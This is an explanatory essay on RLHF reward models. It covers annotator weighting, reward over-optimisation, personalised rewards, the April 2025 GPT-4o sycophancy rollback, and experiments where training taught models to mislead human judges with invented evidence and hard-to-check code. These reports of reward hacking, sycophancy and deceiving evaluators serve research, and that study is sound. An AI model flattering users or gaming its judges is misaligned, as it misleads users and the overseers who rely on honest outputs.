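Even a large gap between two groups may explain little of the variation between individuals. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size prefer response A to response B. If we code each choice as 1 or 0, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance between the groups is 0.1² = 0.01, so group membership explains 4% of the total. Someone who guessed each person's choice from their group would be right 60% of the time.

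Evidence from PRISM suggests that demographics are also weak predictors of people's preferences. Kirk and colleagues compared people who asked nearly the same question, including seven religious and seven non-religious people who asked whether God exists, and found that their preferences still differed from person to person. Demographics had some influence on which topics people chose. After allowing for the type of conversation, 11% of the estimated effects were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%.

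Group differences can matter to a reward model even when group membership explains only a small share of the variation in judgements. The fitted reward ranks A above B when all the annotators come from the first group, and the order reverses when they all come from the second.

### Reweighting the annotators

When a survey has too few respondents from some group, pollsters count each of them more heavily. A developer can do the same by multiplying each comparison's loss by the group's share of users divided by its share of annotators:

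$$-\sum_i \frac{u_{g(i)}}{a_{g(i)}} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,w_i) - r(x_i,l_i)\big)$$

where g(i) is the group of the person who made judgement i. Suppose one group makes up 10% of annotators but 40% of users. In this group, 80% prefer A to B, while 80% of everyone else prefer B. The group's judgements then get a weight of 4, and the others a weight of two thirds.

| | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
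|---|---|---|
| Win rate of A | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% |
| Reward of A minus reward of B | −1.05 | −0.24 |
| Odds of A relative to B in the ideal policy, at β = 0.1 | about 35,000 times lower | about 11 times lower |

The new win rate is correct for the users as a whole, but the assistant will still mostly write B, because the group that mostly wants A is also a minority among users, at two in five.

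Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 annotators who judge this pair once each, the weighted win rate is roughly as reliable as one from 500 randomly chosen users. In a team of forty, four people would represent 40% of users, so one person with unusual preferences would count for a tenth of the result.

Weighting can't help a group with no annotators, and it assumes that the annotators in any other group resemble the rest of that group. An Indian annotator who reads instructions in English and works for a data-labelling platform may have little in common with a farmer who speaks only Hindi, and counting that annotator four times won't add the farmer's view. To calculate the weights, a developer must have recorded who made each judgement and know who the users are. The developer must also decide whether to count non-users who are affected by what the assistant writes,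 such as a tenant whose landlord uses it to write to them.

### Comparing reward models with opinion polls

Researchers first compared chatbots' answers with opinion polls. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues turned Pew Research Center surveys into OpinionQA, a set of questions with answers from different American groups. In 2024, Ryan and colleagues were among those who warned that training for one average user could flatten the differences between groups.

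Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the same idea to seven open reward models, using 493 questions from OpinionQA and 60 groups. Each reward model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted these rewards into probabilities, in proportion to the exponential of each reward, and compared them with the share of a group that had chosen each answer. For N answers in a natural order, such as from "very worried" to "not at all worried", the alignment on one question is

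$$1 - \frac{W(D_{\text{model}}, D_{\text{group}})}{N-1}$$

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. An alignment of 1 means the distributions match exactly.

The level of alignment depended mainly on the reward model. Alignment with PRISM respondents as a whole, calculated with a different distance measure, ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. The order of the groups was more stable. Elle ranked the groups by their alignment with each reward model, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.67. Agreement was strongest on the order of income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and weakest on education (0.42), ethnicity (0.30) and citizenship (0.05). On average, the models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best.

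These results are hard to interpret because the measure favours reward models that have no preference among the answers. Suppose a group splits 20%, 30% and 50% over three ordered answers. A reward model that scores all three equally gets an alignment of 0.85, while one that puts nearly all its probability on the group's most popular answer gets only 0.65, even though it would train an assistant to give that answer. A group could therefore seem well represented partly because its members' answers are spread out. This could also explain why the order of the groups is stable.

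Elle also told the reward models which group to represent, for example by adding that the speaker was born female. The effects were small across three wordings and 180 groups, and the models mostly matched the group better without the description. Most of the data date from 2024, and the seven reward models are older, so newer models may respond differently. Poll answers also differ from what assistants write. Zhang and colleagues found that national differences in the World Values Survey didn't carry over to everyday prompts, so a reward model's match with a poll may be a poor guide to how it scores everyday advice, such as help with a wedding toast.

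### Answers that nobody could choose

Recruiting more people doesn't help if the answer they would have preferred is never among the choices. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the language model writes four secular answers, religious annotators can only say which secular answer they dislike least.

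A judgement changes only the weights on features that differ between the two responses. If ten thousand believers chose between secular answers, the weight on religious comfort would stay the same as in the base model.

Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens by having 21 language models answer the survey's prompts. GPT-4o judged which values each answer expressed. In English, almost all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of the people surveyed scored as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models. On average, a model's set of four answers included a traditional one 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Making the models choose words more randomly didn't reliably make the values more varied. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

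The 41% depends on the same noisy personal scores as before, and people chose from prepared answers while the models wrote their own. Americans also often chose Llama's default, which suggests that many people are content with the usual answer even when others are available. But the finding that the candidate sets are narrow doesn't depend on the personal scores.

Zhang and colleagues propose having one model write all four answers at once, with an instruction to make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. With this method, traditional answers appeared in 60% of sets and survival-oriented ones in 53%.

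They tested whether this makes preferences easier to learn, using prompts from PRISM and three sources of candidate answers. GPT-4o simulated an annotator who always favours one particular value. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these choices, first to imitate the preferred answers and then with DPO. GPT-4o also judged how often the trained model's answers expressed the value better than the original model's, where 50% means no change.

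| Value the simulated annotator wants | Four separate answers from one model | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Four deliberately varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

The simulated annotator's preferences stayed the same throughout, so disagreement can't explain the poor results in the first two columns. One model with the right instruction provided more useful choices than 21 models answering separately. But GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the outcome, so the experiment can't show whether religious users would prefer the retrained assistant. The answers a model treats as traditional may also be caricatures.

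Varied candidates also have drawbacks. Oko and colleagues proved guarantees for RLHF that are strongest when the compared responses come from the starting policy, which would rarely write deliberately varied answers. Such answers also change the set of responses that each one is compared with, which changes every response's Borda count.

### Would a broader pool of annotators help?

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries almost two years later and had them compare four assistants without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and another was the same model trained with DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM judgements. After seeing one answer from each assistant, participants chose the one trained on pooled judgements 28.5% of the time and the ordinary model 22.0%. A version that also adapted to each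 person's past judgements did only slightly better, at 31.8%.

Training on a varied group of people therefore produced an assistant that those people liked better, even without adjusting it to each person. But it may not have learned much about their values, because its answers were longer and allowing for length removed much of its advantage. The participants had also supplied some of the training data. To learn whether the improvement extends to people who weren't asked, researchers would have to leave some participants or countries out of training and test the assistant on them.

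The experiment suggests that people's preferences can persist even as their experience with language models changes. The share of these participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025. Yet 92% agreed that their earlier description of how an AI should behave still reflected what they wanted.

Simulating the missing people would be cheaper than asking them. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, values and wishes for AI, and had it rank the four assistants from that person's conversations. It picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When it held the conversations itself, this fell to 32.3%. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time, so their inconsistency explains only part of GPT-4o's errors.

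Averaged over everyone, the simulated scores for the four assistants correlated with the human scores at 0.98 or higher. But comparing only four assistants is an easy test, and one version of the simulation still reversed the top two. The simulated users also raised different topics, varied less than real people and were much more influenced by where an answer appeared on the screen. GPT-4o is an old model and a newer one might do better, but a developer could check this only by asking real people from the groups in question.

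### Where groups agree

PRISM deliberately encouraged people to discuss their values and controversial subjects, so it overstates how much they disagree about ordinary requests. If someone asks for the capital of France or a program that sorts a list, a correct answer should serve everyone, and the win rates p_g in the formula at the start of this section would be nearly equal. Forty contractors might then be enough, if they can tell which answer is correct.

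The participants' stated priorities partly support this. In the original PRISM survey, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate from 0 to 100 how important it was that an AI have certain qualities. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. But people who agree that accuracy matters can still disagree about which answer is accurate, and these ratings were only weakly related to the reasons people later gave for choosing a response.

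People who agree on the facts can also disagree about how an answer should present them. Two people may accept the same account of a medicine's side effects, but one wants a list and the other wants reassurance first. Community Alignment could help measure how often these preferences differ between groups, because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Ten judgements are too few to compare groups on a single prompt, but researchers could average over hundreds of prompts of the same kind to find where a wider choice of annotators would change the score.

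## What happens when an assistant is trained to raise the score?

Even a reward model fitted to the judgements of well-chosen annotators will overrate some answers. These errors do little harm when the model ranks a handful of finished answers. But training an assistant to raise the score makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those that score highly only because the reward model overrates them.

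### How a small error grows

For a good answer g and an overrated answer h, the formula for the ideal policy gives these odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(h)}{\pi^*(g)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(h)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(g)}\; e^{(r(h)-r(g))/\beta}$$

A case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Suppose the starting policy writes a good answer 99% of the time and an empty apology 1% of the time, and the reward model scores the apology 0.5 higher. If β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, is 1, the ideal policy apologises 1.6% of the time. Lowering β raises this to 11% at 0.2, 60% at 0.1 and 99.6% at 0.05, even though the reward model's error stays the same.

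With only these two responses, more training always makes the assistant worse. A real starting policy also writes mediocre answers that the reward model rightly scores low, and removing those is a real improvement. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three responses, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting policy writes them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a superficial score. If we set the superficial score to 0 for the first two responses and 1 for the third, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the ideal policy changes as follows:

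| β | Average reward | Average true quality | Share of the overrated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.454 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.495 | 0.794 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.818 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 0.559 | 0.780 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 0.626 | 0.471 | 86% |

Training first replaces the mediocre response with the best one. Once the mediocre response is almost gone, the assistant can earn more reward only by writing the third response more often. Average reward rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watches only the reward can't tell that quality has started to fall.

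### Why a low average error isn't enough

Before training, the reward model in this example looks sound because it ranks the two common responses correctly, and only about 4% of random pairs compare the third response with one of the others. A reward model can look much better than this one and still produce a bad policy.

Let a bad kind of response have starting probability p, and let its reward be higher than everything else's by a lead of g. The ideal policy writes it half the time when

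$$g = \beta \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With a β of 0.1, a kind of response that starts at 1 in 100 must score 0.46 higher than other responses to make up half of the trained policy's output, and one that starts at 1 in a million must score 1.38 higher. Suppose the true value of this kind of response is 1 lower than that of the others, which the reward model scores perfectly. The average error over the starting policy's responses is then about 0.015 in the first case and 0.0000024 in the second. Making the bad response rarer shrinks the average error much faster than it raises the lead required. So for any fixed β, the error on data from the starting policy can be arbitrarily close to zero while half of the trained policy's output is bad.

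This argument assumes that training reaches the ideal policy and that there is no limit on how far one reward can exceed the others. If the gap can't exceed 1, then at a β of 0.1 a kind of response must start at about 1 in 22,000 or more to reach half of the output, and a small enough average error does rule out this failure. At a β of 0.02, the threshold is about 1 in 5 × 10²¹, and no test set could show that a kind of response is that rare.

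*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a reward model must be reliable on the kinds of responses that optimisation will lead the assistant to produce, as well as on those people have already labelled. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found in experiments that reward models with similar accuracy led to clearly different amounts of over-optimisation.

### Measuring the rise and fall

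Researchers would need people to judge a great many answers at every stage of training to plot real quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Because the gold model defined quality, they could use it to score any response and see exactly where a proxy went wrong.

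They optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold score with

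$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where a and b are constants that depend on the method, the proxy and the data. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to about 150 responses per prompt, with a gain of 1. With 22,000 responses per prompt, d is 3 and the gain has dropped to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

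Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so the larger policy didn't over-optimise sooner.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in quality to responses that have moved outside the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Their reason is that random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance, then on average half of any increase in the score is real improvement, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

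The experiment doesn't test what happens when annotators themselves choose the wrong answer, because the gold labels were correct by definition.

### What newer work has added

The models in that experiment are long out of date, but later studies have repeatedly found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge quality and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO. Training without a separate reward model, as DPO does, therefore doesn't remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes over-optimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes, and notes that it can begin before training has gone through the data once.

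Gao and colleagues didn't find a neat rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a developer has M comparisons, and the policy may move at most a KL divergence of K from a starting policy that doesn't take quality into account. They prove that the average gain in quality is at most

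$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit comes from the distance the policy may move. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the best of N draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by no more than about σ√(2 ln N).

If p is 0.001, the second limit is 2.5σ with 10,000 comparisons and 3.9σ with a million, so a hundred times as much data allows about 60% more improvement. The largest K that the comparisons can support also rises, from about 3.0 to 7.6. Training beyond the supported K risks over-optimisation.

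Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97–99% of the variation and fitted better than rules in which the gain grew in proportion to the amount of data or its square root. The labels again came from a model, so the test is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for how much human data to collect.

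### Which habits become more common?

Under light optimisation, the ideal policy changes the average amount of a feature f by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}\big(f(y),\, r(y)\big)$$

where the covariance measures how closely the feature and the reward rise and fall together across the starting policy's responses to one prompt. Suppose 20% of answers have headings and score 0.5 higher on average than the rest. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, so at a β of 1 the share with headings rises by about 8 percentage points. The reward model doesn't have to value headings themselves for this to happen. It's enough that answers with headings tend to have something else that it values.

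In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. They made eight edited versions of a reward model, each with a higher or lower reward for headings, list markers, closing summaries or lists of resources. Before training, they calculated how each feature varied with the change in reward and predicted what the policy would do. They then checked the predictions with 54 training runs.

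For six of the eight edits, the forecast got the direction of change right in all 20 cases where that direction was consistent across starting policies, and it explained 82% of the size of the changes. Forecasts based on deleting one feature at a time and recording the drop in reward explained only 50%. Most of the difference was in length, which none of the edits targeted. The tests that rewrite a single feature of an answer therefore show what a reward model scores highly, but they are a weaker guide to what training will produce, because features tend to occur together. The other two edits raised the reward for closing summaries and lowered it for headings, and answers then grew until 48% and 30% of them, respectively, hit the length limit.

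When Wang and colleagues varied β in their experiments, the policy's response levelled off at about half of what the ideal-policy formula implies. Real training can therefore stop well short of the extreme probabilities in the examples above.

Short trial runs were a poor guide to long ones. Wang and colleagues also forecast how far reward would exceed quality, using two stronger reward models as the standard for quality. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranked the edits almost correctly (rank correlation 0.94). By step 200, the ranking had reversed for the artificial edits, though it held for three real upgrades of the reward model.

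### How training amplifies sycophancy

The same covariance determines whether training makes an assistant more likely to endorse a user's false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that light optimisation increases agreement if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections. The increase also depends on how evenly the starting policy splits between agreeing and correcting. If it already corrects the user nearly every time, there are few agreeing responses to amplify.

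Under stronger optimisation, average rewards are no longer enough to predict the result. A few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can dominate the result even if most agreeing responses score below most corrections.

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in reward back to the annotators. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, agreement gets the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing response over a correction is positive. This differs from asking which one usually wins. Suppose the agreeing response wins 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 1% of the time in the tenth. The average is

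$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx -0.28$$

so the reward model favours corrections, although agreement has a slight advantage in most pairs. A few cases in which nearly everyone rejects flattery can outweigh a widespread mild taste for it.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement over correction by adding a user's wrong belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Keeping the highest-scoring of n responses made the assistant more sycophantic on these questions and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

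They also derive the smallest correction that stops the increase. The developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}]}\right\}$$

If all agreeing responses score 0.5 higher than all corrections, λ is 0.5. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this correction in training. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and training against an imperfect detector could reward agreement phrased in ways the detector misses.

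### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was sycophantic, and that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and chooses how much each one counts. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

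For example, suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.8 higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of one half, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.1 lower, so training reduces flattery. At full weight, the combined score is 0.3 higher and training increases flattery.

The warning signs before release were weak. Offline tests generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, early use had shown that the behaviour was not what OpenAI wanted. It changed the model's standing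 instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

The user trial wasn't an independent check, because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had entered the reward. In ChatGPT, the person who rates an answer also wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward models more sycophantic, since people who hold a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that shares it. They haven't tested the conjecture, and neither of OpenAI's accounts reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The episode fits the theory, but how much the thumbs ratings contributed is unknown.

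### When people approve of wrong answers

A controlled experiment had already found that training can raise people's approval without making answers better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs for difficult coding problems. The researchers paid people to judge whether the output was correct, with more pay for correct decisions. Judges had three minutes for a question and ten for a program.

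For the reading task, the researchers used one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another on Chatbot Arena preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs judged correct, before training | After training |
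|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed in any of the three. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, that share rose and people were misled far less often, so the problem was the reward, not the training algorithm. Judges spent slightly longer on the programs after the assistant was trained than before and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

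After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used invented or selectively quoted evidence that people found more convincing. Their wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which made the mistakes harder to find by reading. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and are now old, and the judges worked under time pressure, so the size of the effect may differ for current assistants and more careful users.

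### Does the policy learn what its judges like?

One finding from the programming task suggests that a policy might learn something general about its judges. The judges wrote their own tests, which the model had never seen in training. The trained model's wrong programs could still pass all three to five of a judge's tests, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict what people would test and to write programs that pass those tests.

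A simpler explanation is also possible. Training gave reward to programs that handled easy inputs, and the judges tested programs on easy inputs too. A program that works on easy inputs and fails on hard ones will pass both sets of tests, even if nothing in the model represents a judge.

The forecasting experiment also supports simpler explanations for ordinary changes in style. Wang and colleagues predicted most of what their policy would do from how features and rewards already varied together in its answers, without assuming that the policy understood the reward model. But their policy was small, and the features were headings and lists. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that more capable models might actively manipulate the reward model, and that their own curves might then no longer hold.

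The two explanations make different predictions about preferences that training has never rewarded. A policy that has only learned particular habits should keep them whoever scores its answers. A policy that has learned to write for its scorer should change its behaviour in response to a description of a new scorer's tastes alone. The programming experiment could not distinguish between these explanations because the judges' tests were too similar to the rewarded ones.

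### Stopping early

The simplest defence is to stop training before quality falls. The KL penalty has much the same effect. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve the score reached at any given distance from the starting policy. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

In the three-response example, the best stopping point is a β of about 0.09, but we only know this because we know the true quality. A developer doesn't know it, so they have to ask people to compare versions of the assistant saved at different points in training. This works if people can recognise the better version, which Wen and colleagues' judges often couldn't.

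### Collecting fresh comparisons

Another defence is to repeat RLHF in rounds, each with new comparisons of the current policy's answers. If the policy has begun to write empty apologies, annotators now see many of them and can mark them down.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the total distance d, and the constants stay the same, the gains add up to

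$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

The last term is the benefit of repeating the process. Four rounds add 1.39 × bd compared with one round, and doubling to eight adds only another 0.69 × bd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried this over four rounds, with new labels for 1,000 prompts in each. A 7-billion-parameter reward model again stood in for people. After one round, real quality collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 and fell below the starting policy's. After four rounds, it stayed above the starting policy's even at high divergences. The improvement slowed after the third round, and every variant they tried still over-optimised slightly.

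The best variant trained the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original version each time. Part of its advantage comes from having four times as much data. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one, so judging the policy's current answers helps even without more data. Restarting mattered because over-optimised policies were hard to repair. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy instead, it didn't recover after over-optimising a second time.

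### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. Suppose one of five models scores the empty apology 0.5 above the good answer, and the other four score it 2 below. On average, the apology scores 1.5 below the good answer, so training no longer favours it. This works when the models make different mistakes. But if all five learned from the same data that apologies go with good answers, they will all overrate apologies. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models often disagreed about the best response. They concluded that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it.

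Wolf and colleagues averaged the reward models from successive rounds and found no significant gain over using the latest one alone. They also tried giving each answer the lowest of the models' scores, so that it had to satisfy all of them. Neither method matched retraining on all the data when the reward models had 70 million parameters, but both came close by the fourth round with 160 million. These models are tiny by current standards, so the results may differ at the sizes developers use.

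Neither new comparisons nor ensembles can correct a mistake that annotators keep making. If people approve a wrong program because it passes their tests, they will approve it again in the next round, and every reward model trained on their judgements will learn to reward it.

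## Would several pictures, or written principles, serve better than one score?

New comparisons and ensembles of reward models make a score harder to exploit, but everyone's preferences are still combined into one score. A developer could instead keep separate scores for different criteria or different people, or have a language model apply written rules.

### Separate scores for separate criteria

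In the simplest version, the developer trains one reward model on judgements of helpfulness and another on judgements of harmlessness, then adds the two scores with chosen weights:

$$r(x,y) = w_1\,r_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + w_2\,r_{\text{harmless}}(x,y)$$

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues suggest varying the weight of each score with the context, so a coding tool and a tutor for children could use the same scores differently. A pooled reward model also has weights, but nobody chooses them. Zeng and colleagues point out that when datasets are mixed, each one is weighted by its share of the comparisons.

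Separate scores require a record of which criterion each annotator applied, and developers need a way to choose the weight of each score. They could ask people how much each criterion matters to them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) studies how the importance that PRISM participants gave to eight qualities in an AI relates to how they rated actual responses. Developers would still have to turn such answers into weights, and someone who rates the importance of accuracy at 90 and fluency at 45 may not want accuracy to count twice as much.

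Siththaranjan and colleagues found that a reward model trained on one of two criteria did better on that criterion than a model trained on both. This suggests that separate scores could help, but the researchers didn't test a weighted sum of the two scores, which would have to trade one criterion against the other.

Equal weights may not give the criteria equal influence. Suppose 90% of annotators agree on which of two answers is less harmful, but only 70% agree on which is more helpful. The Bradley–Terry score gaps are 2.20 and 0.85, so harmlessness counts 2.6 times as much only because more annotators agree about it. A weighted sum also can never rank some compromises first. Suppose one answer scores 1 and 0 on the two criteria, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the third answer always scores 0.45, while one of the others scores at least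 0.5.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, put mandatory requirements strictly above matters of degree. Their reward model, ReVeR, scores each hard rule 0 or 1 and each graded principle from 0 to 100, then computes

$$S = m + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

where m is the number of hard rules that the response meets and p̄ is its average score on the principles. The second term is always below 1, so no amount of polish makes up for a broken rule. A response that meets three hard rules and averages 20 on the principles scores 3.20, while one that meets two and averages 100 scores 2.99. But all hard rules count equally. A response that breaks a safety rule and meets three formatting rules beats a safe one that meets only one formatting rule.

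### Personal weights on shared features

Separate criteria don't help when people disagree about how much each criterion matters. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give each person i their own weights on features that everybody shares:

$$r_i(x,y) = \theta_i \cdot \psi(x,y)$$

Training fits the features ψ to everybody's comparisons and the weights θ_i to that person's own.

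Suppose answers to a question about a medicine's side effects differ in whether they include a full list and whether they include reassurance. Ana picks the list alone over a plain answer 73% of the time, so her weight on lists is 1. She picks the list over reassurance alone 88% of the time, which puts the two weights 2 apart, so her weight on reassurance is −1. Ben doesn't care about lists but picks reassurance over the list 88% of the time, so his weights are 0 for lists and 2 for reassurance. In their combined choices, the list beats the plain answer 62% of the time and ties with reassurance, so a single model trained equally on both people gives each feature a weight of 0.47.

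| Answer | Ana's score | Ben's score | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| List only | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Reassurance only | −1 | 2 | 0.47 |
| List and reassurance | 0 | 2 | 0.94 |

The single score ranks the answer with both features first, although Ana would choose the bare list over it 73% of the time. Her own weights rank the list first. They can also rank answers on a subject she has never judged, such as a leaking tap, if the network detects the same two features there. But because she has only one weight for reassurance, they will rank some answers incorrectly if she wants bare lists about medicine but reassurance after a bereavement.

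Sharing features greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Suppose the network describes each answer with 4,096 numbers, and training reduces these to 10 shared features. Separate linear models for 1,000 people would need about 4.1 million weights. The shared version needs about 41,000 weights to define the features, plus 10 for each person, or 10,000 in total. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only 10 weights.

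Park and colleagues' guarantees assume that the shared features can express everyone's tastes and that the people in the data differ enough to reveal all of those features. If nobody in the data cares about religious comfort, training may leave out that feature, and then no set of weights could express the preference of a believer who joins later.

### How many judgements does each person need?

Park and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the loss from imperfectly learned weights shrinks no faster than √(k/n), where k is the number of shared features and n is the number of comparisons from that person. Halving this loss therefore takes four times as many judgements from the same person, however many other people take part.

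In the example, with three comparisons from Ana, the estimate of her gap of 2 between the list and reassurance would have a standard error of about 1.8, making it nearly useless. With twenty comparisons, the error would fall to about 0.7. PRISM has about twenty per person on average, but *EXACT* (2026) notes that some people gave only about ten.

Fewer judgements are enough if people fall into a few types. Suppose everyone is like either Ana or Ben, and both types are equally common. If a person chooses the list over reassurance once, the chance that they are like Ana is 88%. After three such choices, it is 99.8%. Poddar and colleagues used this idea in a 2024 method that infers a hidden user variable, a short list of numbers, from a person's earlier choices and gives it to the reward model as an extra input. *P-GenRM* (2026), which has a language model write a personalised assessment before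 scoring, uses three past choices per user.

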